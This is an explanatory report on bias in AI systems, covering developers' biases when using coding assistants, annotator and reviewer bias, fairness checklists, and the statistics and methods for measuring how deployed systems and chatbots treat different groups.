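Cowgill and colleagues ran their trial in 2019, when engineers wrote most of their code themselves. According to GitHub, more than 92% of developers now use AI coding tools, so a large part of a developer's job is judging code suggested by these tools. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched 14 developers work for an hour each on their own projects with assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot.

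The researchers recorded 2,013 actions, of which 808 involved an AI assistant. They linked 56.4% of these to at least one cognitive bias, compared with 43.7% of the other actions. The most common bias was taking a quick result without thinking about later problems, followed by trusting a suggestion because it came from a machine. One developer, who did not want to deal with HTML, pasted in ChatGPT's solution without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant, and after seven minutes he had a version that ran without errors.

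The comparison does not prove that assistants cause biased decisions, because developers may turn to them for harder or duller work. The researchers also had to judge from people's words and actions whether a bias was present. But the habit of accepting any code that runs could easily affect fairness. For example, if an assistant adds a line that deletes incomplete records, the program will still run, and the developer may never check whose records were deleted.

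In a survey, another 22 developers suggested countermeasures, including writing tests before code, trying a problem alone before consulting the assistant, asking it to explain its suggestions, and comparing several solutions. The researchers add that toolmakers could slow people down slightly, for instance by requiring confirmation before generated code goes into a project. They did not test any of these ideas.

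### What checklists can add

A checklist makes reminders part of a project's routine, so they do not depend on anyone's memory. *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) describes how Madaio, Vaughan, Stark and Wallach, of Microsoft Research, designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from a dozen companies. They asked how the practitioners dealt with fairness problems at the time, what they wanted from a checklist, what worried them about it, and how their organisations might use one. They then revised the checklist repeatedly with the practitioners' help.

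This is a sensible way to make a checklist usable, but those questions do not show whether teams that use it build fairer systems. The designers also recognised that a procedure cannot by itself resolve conflicts between values. For example, a checklist can make a team record that its model wrongly rejects more women than men, but someone still has to decide whether to delay the release.

Badly designed checklists can be a burden. *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (2022) cites research in which practitioners felt disoriented, unprepared or overwhelmed by fairness tools and checklists. Some worked in hostile organisations that obstructed their fairness work or did not pay them for it. The paper also warns that companies can use fairness measures for show, and that tools can obscure who is responsible. It points to checklists that fit a team's existing workflow as a better approach.

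Many teams still have no consistent routine for checking fairness. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), based on interviews with 26 practitioners, found that teams often relied on proxies or improvised tests. Six practitioners described fairness as negotiable, and four as a core value. A checklist is unlikely to change much if managers treat all its items as negotiable.

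### A procedure for a development team

The evidence supports some steps much better than others, and no study has tested them together. A team could combine them as follows:

1. Before building a model, compare the training data with the people the system will serve, group by group. Where they differ, collect better data or correct the sample. This step has the strongest support. Since most engineers in the experiment did not follow written guidance on corrections, it seems wiser to give the job to someone who has used the methods before, though nobody has tested that arrangement.

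2. Give the reminder together with the data, as Cowgill and colleagues did, and make it specific: "Women make up a fifth of these records but half of our applicants." Further reminders before the team chooses labels or sets the threshold are a reasonable extension, but an untested one. Measure bias separately from accuracy, because a reminder may improve only the second.

3. For each major decision, require a short written record of the alternatives, at least one drawback and at least one risk. This adapts the techniques from Borowa and colleagues' workshop, where participants spoke rather than wrote. Spread the decisions over several meetings so that people do not rush.

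4. Ask two or more people from different backgrounds to review the work separately before they discuss it. Where the budget allows, have them build separate models and average the predictions. The experiment supports averaging, at least for prediction errors, but the case for mixed review teams is only an analogy.

5. Attach the checklist to a meeting that already takes place, such as the one that approves a release, and name a person who can delay the release if the answers are unsatisfactory. Practitioners' accounts suggest that this authority matters, but no trial has measured its effect.

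For the health-care cost algorithm, the written record in the third step might have looked like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What will the model predict? | Future medical costs |
| What are the alternatives? | Avoidable costs, or the number of active chronic conditions |
| What is one drawback? | Costs reflect the care people receive, which may be less than they need |
| What is one risk? | Patients with poor access to care may get scores that are too low |
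| How will we check? | Compare how ill patients with the same score are, by race |

Only someone who knows how American health care generates bills could fill in the third row, so the team should include such a person when it chooses the target.

A company that builds many models can test the uncertain steps itself. For example, it could randomly assign some projects to use the written record, then have people who do not know which projects used it compare the finished models. They would measure each model's errors by group on representative data and, as in the engineers' experiment, run pairs of cases that differ only in gender. Surveys of how useful developers found the record would not show whether it reduced bias in the models.

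## Training annotators and reviewers

Annotators and reviewers also affect how fairly a system treats people, but training only the development team leaves them out. Annotators supply the labels that a model learns from, so if many of them misjudge the same kind of case, the model learns to misjudge it too. Reviewers check a model's advice for bias and other problems before an organisation acts on it. Both groups judge one case after another, so each case is an obvious time to remind them about bias.

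### How annotators' judgements enter a model

Developers of software that detects hate speech often pay crowd workers, who do small tasks online, to label posts as offensive or harmless. A model then learns to imitate the labels. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined how this affects posts in African American English, a dialect used by many African Americans and some other people. One public detector gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", an equally harmless sentence in the dialect, a score of 95%.

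The researchers found the same pattern in two widely used collections of labelled tweets. In one, with about 25,000 tweets, the likelihood that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". A model trained on those labels had a false positive rate of 46.3% for tweets in the dialect, against 9.0% for tweets in English more typical of White users. These figures may understate the problem because they treat the annotators' labels as correct. If annotators had marked a harmless tweet as offensive and the model did the same, it was not counted as a false positive.

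Hiring experts does not necessarily prevent biased labels. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found racial bias in every dataset it tested, including one that experts had labelled. The model trained on the experts' labels flagged tweets in language typical of Black users as sexist at almost twice the rate of other tweets. Annotators in Venezuela labelled another dataset, and its creators had not considered whether the annotators understood English well enough. A reminder about bias would do little to help annotators who misunderstand the text.

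### Reminding annotators

Sap and colleagues then tested a reminder on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They took 1,351 tweets and collected five judgements of each in three conditions, using different workers for each condition. The control group saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its likely dialect, with instructions to treat this as a clue to the author's race. The researchers asked a third group to consider the author's likely race directly. The workers judged whether each tweet offended them and whether it could offend anyone. These are the shares of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English:

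| Question | No reminder | Told the dialect | Asked to consider race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

Both reminders significantly changed the answers to the first question, but only the one about race significantly changed the answers to the second.

This is a large effect for a few lines of text, but labeling fewer tweets "offensive" does not necessarily make the labels more accurate. The researchers had no independent record of which tweets were offensive, and they acknowledge that some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Such workers might also excuse real abuse. Three quarters of the workers described themselves as White, so a different workforce might respond differently. The researchers also did not train a model on the new labels, so the experiment does not show whether those labels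 would make a system fairer. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that reminders of this kind sometimes strengthen annotators' implicit biases instead of suppressing them.

Telling workers a tweet's dialect gives them a fact about the tweet, while other reminders ask them to watch their own opinions. In *LimitBias!*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju compared the annotations of workers detecting bias in text with the workers' own opinions on the same topics. In *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments* (2019), the team then tested messages that make workers aware of their biases. Such messages demand more of workers, who have to notice that an opinion is affecting them and then correct for it by the right amount, so the result for dialect may not carry over to these messages.

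Later work suggests that some differences between annotators come from beliefs that a short reminder is unlikely to change. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports that annotators who endorsed racist beliefs more strongly judged anti-Black posts to be toxic less often, and posts in African American English more often. Good intentions are not enough either. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), White annotators and liberal annotators rated tweets in African American English as slightly more racist than tweets that were merely vulgar, while Black annotators and conservative annotators did not.

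Task design also matters. In a dissertation on annotation, Beck found that people became slightly less likely to label statements as hateful or offensive as they worked through a task. Draws, Rieger and colleagues wrote *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* for the people who commission labels. They point out that anchoring and confirmation bias go unnoticed in crowdsourced data unless someone checks for them. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues invite workers to reflect on how their social position informs each judgement. They aim to record where a label came from because developers often treat annotators as interchangeable.

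Developers can also correct labels without changing the annotators. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes researchers who used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite tweets from African American English into English more typical of White users. If the rewritten tweet had a harmless label, they labeled the original harmless too. This method depends on the rewrite keeping the original meaning. Even perfect labels can produce a biased model. If words for a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", appear mostly in abusive examples, the model can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse.

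### How reviewers respond to biased advice

Annotators usually judge a case from scratch, while reviewers see the model's suggestion. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) explains that this suggestion can anchor a reviewer's judgment, and that a strong first impression of an AI system can affect how people see its later outputs. Yet many employers rely on reviewers. In a survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), only 21% of companies let AI reject job applicants without human review.

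Wilson and colleagues tested this safeguard with 528 people recruited online in the United States. In each round, participants read a job description and five résumés and chose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic (depending on the participant's group), and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The four qualified candidates were all men with work histories of similar quality, which the researchers generated with ChatGPT and checked with other volunteers. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student association, indicated race. Anyone who chose three qualified candidates had to pick two of one race and one of the other.

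Participants had four minutes per round. They had no advice in the first round. In each of the other three, a simulated AI system marked each candidate with a tick or a cross. Its advice was neutral in one of these rounds, moderately biased in one and severely biased in one, in random order. The moderate bias either matched or reversed the average preferences of three real language models that the researchers had tested on similar résumés. Under severe bias, the system recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

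After exclusions, the analysis covered 1,526 screenings. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose more White candidates than others. High-status jobs included nurse practitioner and sales engineer, and low-status jobs included housekeeper and usher.

| AI advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Moderately favoured White candidates | 75.0% | 70.4% |
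| Severely favoured White candidates | 90.4% | 84.8% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25.0% | 22.7% |
| Severely favoured the other group | 9.3% | 13.8% |

Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose about evenly. Under severe bias, the advice was completely one-sided and participants followed it up to about 90% of the time, which suggests slight resistance. Under moderate bias, their choices did not differ significantly from the system's recommendations. This result is more worrying for employers because the moderate level of bias came from real models and is harder to spot in a handful of cases. If an employer later trains a model on such choices, the model can pick up the bias.

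Distrusting the advice did little to protect participants from its bias. Those who called it poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when it severely favoured the other group. Among those who said the advice was unimportant, severe bias changed choices by only 4% on average when it fitted racial stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it ran against them. These participants may have recognised only the kind of bias they expected, although this part of the analysis was exploratory.

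The experiment probably made biased advice unusually easy to follow. The qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could use the advice as a tiebreaker without choosing a much weaker candidate. A recruiter may have better reasons to disagree, such as seeing that the software has rejected the strongest applicant. Some participants were also inattentive. The researchers discarded 345 of 2,300 screenings, or 15%, because the participant had chosen the unqualified candidate. The results are strong evidence that a human check can fail, but they do not establish how often professional recruiters would fail.

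### Did taking an IAT help?

About half of the participants took an implicit association test (IAT) on race and social status before screening résumés, and the others took it afterwards. The paper's results are much weaker than those in the University of Washington's press account, which reports that "bias dropped 13%" among those who took the test first and suggests that companies might reduce bias by including such tests in hiring training.

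Task order had a significantly different effect on choices for high-status and low-status jobs (p = .006). Participants who screened résumés first favoured White candidates more for high-status than for low-status jobs, and taking the IAT first reduced or reversed this difference. The 13% figure comes from particular comparisons within that pattern. For high-status jobs, preference for Black candidates was 13.0% higher and for Hispanic candidates 12.7% higher among those who took the IAT first. For Asian candidates, the pattern came mainly from a 12.6% lower preference in low-status jobs. None of the pairwise comparisons was statistically significant.

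More importantly, this pattern combines all the rounds, including those with neutral advice or none. It shows which candidates people preferred for which jobs, but not whether they resisted biased advice. If the IAT helped them resist, it should have changed how strongly they responded to the advice. The test for such a change narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .058), and there was no sign that the change depended on job status (p = .62). Even a significant result on the first test would have shown only that responses to advice differed, not that people followed biased advice less.

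The press account therefore misdescribes a shift in some preferences as a general fall in bias. Wilson and colleagues also overstate their results when they conclude that IATs can make people more resilient to biased recommendations, which their data neither rule out nor establish. Participants' IAT scores also did not help predict their choices.

The experiment also provides little evidence about bias training as companies run it. To hide the study's purpose, the researchers presented the IAT as a test of speed and accuracy and explained the real purpose only at the end. Participants did not discuss their results or learn techniques for countering bias. A trial of reviewer training would need to include both the discussion and the techniques, then compare how often trained and untrained reviewers accept advice that the researchers know to be biased.

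### Child-welfare staff who disagreed with a tool

Reviewers sometimes reduce a tool's disparities. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have used a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on county records such as the family's earlier contact with child services. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with a policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more. The gap in investigation rates between Black and White children would have been 20 percentage points under that policy, and was 9 points when staff decided with the tool's help.

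The county then supplied corrected data, and the researchers repeated their work. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, report these rates of investigation:

| Who decided | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
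| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held up, but the first row shows that the gap barely changed when the tool was introduced, so the staff mainly kept the tool from widening it. A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer, because the need for protection may differ between groups. The data cannot settle whether the staff's decisions were better overall. In the first analysis, the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it, but with the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate.

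In 2021, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 of the staff to find out how they did this. The staff considered the allegation itself, which they thought the tool did not properly account for. They also believed that the tool scored families too high if they appeared often in public records. In one case, the family had used public mental health services more than 50 times and the score was 20, the maximum. The caseworker wanted to close the report because an investigation would achieve nothing when the child was already in custody. Five caseworkers also allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. Others said they ignored race, and a supervisor described the smaller gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". These explanations are plausible but unproven, because the staff gave them at least three years after the decisions in the data.

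A randomised trial in Colorado provides stronger evidence that staff and a tool can improve on each other. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children whose cases went to teams of about five child-protection workers. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could see a score predicting whether the child would enter foster care. Among children whose teams could see the score, a combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower than among the other children. Injury admissions were 21% lower, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

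Here the tool seems to have corrected the staff's decisions. Without it, Black children with below-average risk scores were 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with similarly low scores. When teams could see the score, the rates were similar. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. They concluded that the teams probably did better, and that the teams' judgement protected Hispanic and low-income children from excessive investigation.

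### What reviewers need to catch bias

These studies reach different conclusions partly because they make different comparisons. Wilson and colleagues found that biased advice did harm when they compared people who received it with people who didn't. Cheng and colleagues compared people using a tool with the tool alone, and found that the people helped. Both findings can be true of the same system. Even in the hiring experiment, when the advice was severely biased, participants were slightly less one-sided than the advice.

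The reviewers' circumstances also differed. The child-welfare staff knew about the current allegation, whereas participants in the hiring experiment had no good reason, based on the résumés, to prefer one qualified candidate to another. Allegheny caseworkers made a recommendation before they ran the tool, and the Colorado teams heard the full allegation before they looked at the score, while the hiring participants saw the advice alongside the résumés. The hiring participants also decided alone, whereas staff in both counties consulted colleagues. The Colorado tool improved fairness more in larger teams.

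Professional experience does not by itself prevent biased decisions. Cheng and colleagues cite Albright's study of American judges who received risk scores when setting bail. The judges departed from the algorithm's recommendations in ways that made their decisions more racially unequal than either those recommendations or judges' earlier decisions without the algorithm.

The Colorado workers' training covered the tool rather than their own unconscious biases. Before the trial, they worked through example cases where the score should not decide whether to investigate. A child with no history of contact with child services could have a low score, but state law still required an investigation if someone made a clear allegation of sexual abuse. A high score did not justify an investigation if the new allegation fell short of the legal definition of abuse or neglect. Because Grimon and Mills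 randomised access to the score but not the training, nobody knows how much the examples contributed.

An organisation could copy these conditions by having reviewers record a provisional decision before seeing the advice and teaching them what information the model lacks. Reviewers also need the authority to disagree. In Allegheny County, the highest scores required an investigation unless a supervisor documented a reason for overriding them, and supervisors did so for 21% of these children.

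To check whether review is reducing a gap between groups, an organisation can compare the gap before and after it:

share of the gap that remains = gap in final decisions ÷ gap in the model's advice

With the corrected Allegheny figures, this ratio is 7.1 ÷ 17.9, or about 0.4. A result near 1 means reviewers are passing the gap on almost unchanged, as participants did with moderately biased advice in the hiring experiment. The organisation can also mix in test cases with deliberately biased advice and count how many the reviewers catch, as long as no real applicant or family depends on the answer.

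## Measuring a deployed system's treatment of different groups

Anyone checking a deployed system for unfairness has to choose which decisions to record, which groups to compare, which measure to use and how many cases to wait for. It is best to make these choices before seeing any results, because Simson and colleagues showed that an operator who chooses afterwards can often find a test that the system passes.

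### Which decisions to record

Hiring usually involves several decisions. Software scores and ranks the applications, a recruiter picks from the ranking, and the employer hires someone. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that the researchers designed with the Spanish recruitment site InfoJobs. They recommend measuring fairness in who applies, what the software recommends and who gets the job. An employer that records only the hires cannot tell whether a gap between groups came from the pool of applicants, the software or the recruiters.

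A useful log records, for each case, the model's version, its score, the threshold in force, any change a reviewer made, the final decision and eventually the outcome. Without the version and threshold, an analyst who sees a gap between groups widen cannot tell whether an update caused it or different people started applying. If the software ranks applicants, it produces no yes-or-no decisions to count, so analysts can measure exposure, which gives more weight to places near the top of the list, where recruiters are more likely to look.

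An average across all applicants can hide gaps at small employers. Suppose a site has nine small employers that each have 100 applicants and select women 10 percentage points less often than men, and one large employer with 9,100 applicants and no gap. The average gap is 0.9 points if every applicant counts equally and 9 points if every employer does. He et al. recommend reporting both averages.

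### Which groups to compare

Many discrimination laws cover sex, race, age and disability, so these are a natural starting list, but someone still has to decide how to divide people into groups. InfoJobs divided its users into under 27, 27 to 37 and over 37, based on the ages of people on the site. This puts a 60-year-old in the same group as a 40-year-old, so unfair treatment of people near retirement could go unnoticed in the group's average.

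Combinations of groups matter too, because a system can treat women and Black people well on average and still treat Black women badly. But every extra split makes the groups smaller and adds comparisons that could show a gap by chance. If ten groups of 100 people all have a true approval rate of 50%, the gap between the highest and lowest observed rates will average about 15 percentage points. Naming the comparisons in advance reduces this problem. Narla (2026) did this in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* when calculating ratios between groups, instead of picking the most extreme pair from the results.

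### Which measure to use

Suppose a model flags benefit claims for fraud investigation. An operator could compare groups on any of these measures:

- selection rate = people flagged ÷ everyone in the group
- false positive rate = honest people flagged ÷ all honest people in the group
- false positive share = honest people flagged ÷ everyone in the group
- false discovery rate = honest people flagged ÷ all people flagged in the group

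An honest claimant would care most about the false positive rate, which is their own risk of a needless investigation. The false positive share shows how heavily mistaken investigations fall on the group as a whole, and Amsterdam used it to test a model that flagged welfare applications. The false discovery rate shows how many investigations are wasted. In this invented example, the measures disagree:

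| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claimants | 200 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claimants flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Selection rate | 24% | 17% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive share | 8% | 9% |
| False discovery rate | 33% | 53% |

Honest people in both groups are equally likely to be wrongly flagged, so the model looks fair by its false positive rate. It treats group A worse by selection rate and group B worse by the other two measures.

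Better engineering will seldom remove this conflict. As Narla notes, Alexandra Chouldechova proved in 2017 that several fairness measures cannot all be equal when groups differ in their true rates, except under narrow conditions. The reason is that the measures depend on one another:

false positive rate = hit rate × [true rate ÷ (1 − true rate)] × [false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate)]

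The true rate is the share of claimants who commit fraud, and the hit rate is the share of those people whom the model flags. In group A, the model flags 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 10%, of honest claimants. To give group B the same false discovery rate without changing its hit rate, the model could flag only 40 of the group's 900 honest claimants, or 4.4%. An honest person in group A would then be more than twice as likely to be investigated. When the true rates differ, the groups can have the same false discovery rate and the same share of honest claimants flagged only if the model catches a larger share of the fraud in group B or never flags an honest person.

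Requiring equal selection rates causes a similar conflict. A model with the same hit rate and false positive rate for both groups will flag a larger share of the group where fraud is more common, unless the model is no better than guessing.

The choice should therefore depend on which mistake does the most harm. In investigations, the worst mistake is usually flagging honest people. For loans or medical programmes, it may be turning away people who qualify, so the operator should compare how often that happens in each group. The operator should also check how the figures used as true rates were collected. If officials used to investigate group A more often, their records will contain more of its fraud even if its members committed no more than anyone else.

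The best-known cutoff is the four-fifths rule, a guideline from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. It uses this ratio:

ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most favoured group

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio of selection rates below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. Researchers now apply the rule far beyond hiring, but Narla points out that US lending law does not adopt it, and He and colleagues add that European law sets no uniform cutoff. The rule also works poorly when being selected is harmful. If a model flags 4% of one group and 2% of another for investigation, 96% and 98% are not flagged. The ratio of those two rates is 0.98, which passes the rule even though people in the first group are twice as likely to be flagged.

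A gap in selection rates may also have a legitimate explanation, such as a difference in relevant qualifications. Ferrara proposes testing whether group membership still predicts a person's rank after accounting for such differences. The result depends on which differences the analyst accepts as legitimate. For example, accounting for medical costs would have hidden the disparity in the health-care algorithm.

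Equal rates don't guarantee equal treatment either, because a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another. To detect this, Ferrara trains a second model to predict people's groups from how much each feature contributed to their results. If it predicts better than chance, the features' contributions differ between groups. This can happen because the groups differ in a relevant feature, so it is a reason to investigate rather than proof of discrimination.

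### How many cases are enough

Suppose a lender approves 60% of one group and 55% of another. It wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when no gap exists. With groups of equal size, the number of people it needs in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the approval rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 0.60 and 0.55, the lender needs about 1,530 people per group.

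If the smaller group makes up only a tenth of applicants and has the lower approval rate, the larger group is nine times its size. The number needed from the smaller group becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₂(1 − p₂) + p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ 9] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The test needs data on about 860 people from the smaller group and roughly 7,750 from the larger one. A lender that makes 2,000 decisions a month sees only 200 people from the smaller group each month, so collecting enough data takes over four months. The ratio of the two approval rates is 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule throughout that period.

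After one month, the same lender could reliably detect only gaps of about 10 points or more. For a group that makes up 1% of applicants, finding the 5-point gap would take more than three years. Error measures can take even longer because only some cases count towards them. If a model flags 5% of claims, for example, only one claim in 20 counts towards the false discovery rate.

Fixed cutoffs don't account for group size, so the ten identical groups of 100 people described earlier would usually fail the four-fifths rule by chance. Ferrara found that such cutoffs often flag noise in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones, and proposed statistical tests that adapt to group size. The tests also give the smallest gap the data could reveal, so that nobody mistakes a lack of evidence for fairness.

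He and colleagues recommend setting a minimum number of cases and showing a margin of error beside each figure. If a lender approves 110 of 200 applicants, the approval rate is 55%, give or take about 7 points. The lender should also decide in advance when to run the test, since checking every month raises the chance of a false alarm.

### When group membership is unrecorded

Many organisations do not know the race, religion or disability of the people their systems assess. They can ask people, infer these traits from other data, or have an outside body collect the information and compute the results in encrypted form.

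Asking people which groups they belong to gives them control over how they describe themselves, but it creates a record that someone could leak or misuse. Applicants may also fear that their answers will count against them. EU data protection law prohibits companies from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Consent is one exception, but He and colleagues explain that an employer generally cannot rely on it, because applicants may not feel free to refuse. They suggest that an independent third party ask instead, after applicants have received their results.

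That timing makes consent freer but may distort the answers. Suppose an employer selects 300 of 1,000 minority applicants, and 60% of the successful ones and 30% of the rejected ones answer the survey. The respondents will be 180 successful and 210 rejected applicants, so the measured selection rate will be 46% instead of 30%. If willingness to answer depends only on the hiring result, an analyst can correct for this by giving rejected respondents more weight. If it also depends on the person's group in unmeasured ways, that correction will fail. He and colleagues do not establish how much hiring results affect people's willingness to share.

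In the United States, where lenders generally may not ask about race except for certain loans such as mortgages, analysts often infer it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). This combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. For each race, it multiplies two numbers, then scales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1:

share of people with the surname who belong to that race × share of that race's population who live in the neighbourhood

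Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are White. One in 10,000 Black Americans lives in the applicant's neighbourhood, compared with one in 40,000 White Americans. The two products are 0.00004 and 0.000015, so the applicant has a 73% probability of being Black. (All these figures are invented.)

BISG can easily be wrong about an individual, for instance someone who took a spouse's surname. Random errors make gaps look smaller. If a lender approves 60% of White and 50% of Black applicants, but a fifth of those classified as Black are White, the Black approval rate will appear to be 52%. Other errors can exaggerate a gap. An analyst who counts only people with a high probability of being Black will mostly select residents of heavily Black neighbourhoods, who may have lower incomes than other Black applicants. Using the probabilities as weights avoids that cutoff but still mixes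 people from different groups. Asking a random sample of applicants their race would help show how large these errors are.

Inferring people's race avoids having to ask them, but it also means that a company guesses it without their knowledge, using data they gave for another purpose. The method does not work for disability or sexual orientation, or in countries whose censuses do not record race.

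With encrypted computation, the approach that He and colleagues developed, the employer never receives anyone's answer. Suppose an applicant tells the third party that they belong to group 3. The third party's software picks a random number, such as 58,214, and splits the answer into two parts: 58,217 for the employer and −58,214 for itself. It then deletes the original answer. Neither part reveals the group, but the two organisations can run a joint calculation that adds the parts in encrypted form and reveals only group totals. People who decline to answer get a dummy code, split in the same way, so the employer cannot tell who answered.

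The calculation itself adds almost no error, whereas methods that protect privacy by adding noise can make results for small groups unreliable. But it does not correct for people who decline to answer. The privacy protection fails if the two organisations pool their parts, and a total for a very small group could still reveal something about its members.

InfoJobs tried the system on 1,778,532 applications from the first half of 2024, and the calculations took about 46 minutes. But the site used only age and gender, which users had already given it, and acted as the third party itself. The trial therefore shows that the method is fast enough for regular use, but it didn't test whether applicants would trust an outsider with their ethnicity. Building the system took a data scientist about five months, and the hardest part was helping staff and clients interpret the results correctly.

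### When the true outcome is missing

A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so it can calculate approval rates but not the share of good borrowers it refuses. Suppose it approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group, and 570 of them repay. Of the 400 it refused, anywhere from none to all might have repaid, so it could have refused anywhere from 0% to 41% of the group's good borrowers.

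To narrow this range, the lender could approve some of the refused applicants at random. If it lends to 50 of the 400 and 30 repay, it can estimate that 240 of the 400 would have repaid. That would mean its usual policy turns away about 30% of the group's good borrowers, though with a sample this small the true figure could easily lie between 25% and 34%. The lender loses money on the loans that go bad, and the results may take years.

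Comparing repayment among approved applicants is easier but can mislead. If one group's borrowers repay more often, the lender may have held that group to a higher standard, or the group may include more people with very secure finances. Comparing repayment among borrowers just above the approval threshold is more informative. Obermeyer and colleagues used a similar approach when they compared the illnesses of patients with the same risk score.

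Fraud investigators have a similar problem because they seldom learn whether people they did not investigate committed fraud. The false positive share is useful here because calculating it needs only the results of the investigations and the size of the group. Finding out how much fraud the model misses requires random checks of people it did not flag.

In hiring, even the meaning of "qualified" can be uncertain. Labelling every applicant by hand is impractical on a large site, so operators may use a software matching score instead. He et al. warn that this can bias the measurement itself.

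Audit studies compare applications that differ only in a detail such as the name, so they don't need an outcome. In an American experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious applications and found that those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly Black names. Such studies can also expose flaws in other measures. Narla describes work by Sariola and colleagues in which adjusted hiring data appeared fair by the usual measures, but audit data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

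### Measuring chatbots

A company that uses a chatbot to screen job applicants can compare selection rates across groups. Developers need other methods for everyday conversations, in which a chatbot may write a story or explain a contract without approving or refusing anyone. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can prescribe fair outcomes for such varied uses, so providers and the organisations that deploy their systems should follow set processes instead.

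*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, adapted the audit study by replaying users' requests with only the stored first name changed. The researchers drew on 1.1 million English prompts from ChatGPT Plus subscribers and compared names associated with two genders and four racial groups. They replayed only the opening message, because a different answer might have led the user to write something else next.

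Another language model then compared the answers. If the chatbot suggests nursing to Mary and medicine to John, the pair fits a harmful stereotype. But chatbots vary their answers at random, so the researchers subtracted pairs that went the other way:

net stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

If the chatbot suggests each career to everyone half the time, a quarter of the pairs will fit the stereotype, a quarter will reverse it, and the net rate will be zero.

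The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. Across random prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%, but it varied by task. When users asked for a story, the rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, was above 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers also compared versions of the same models and found that the final stage of training, which rewards preferred answers, had made these biases roughly 3 to 12 times smaller.

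When the researchers showed the grading model which answer had gone to which group, it labeled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, even after they swapped the groups. They fixed this by hiding the groups and having it predict which answer would stereotypically go to which group. Its ratings then agreed closely with people's on gender but less closely on race, so the racial results are less certain.

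Changing the user's name tests only how the chatbot responds to the name, so it misses bias connected to how people write or what they ask about. For example, Eloundou and colleagues cite research in which GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users whose profiles described them as having weaker English. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats.

OpenAI still used a version of the name test in 2026. The system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report released with the model, describes more than 600 prompts that had produced a lot of bias in an older model, GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI considers these prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by ten to estimate the bias in normal use. This method makes it easy to compare models, but the estimate is rough. A newer model may have different weaknesses that prompts chosen for an older one could miss.

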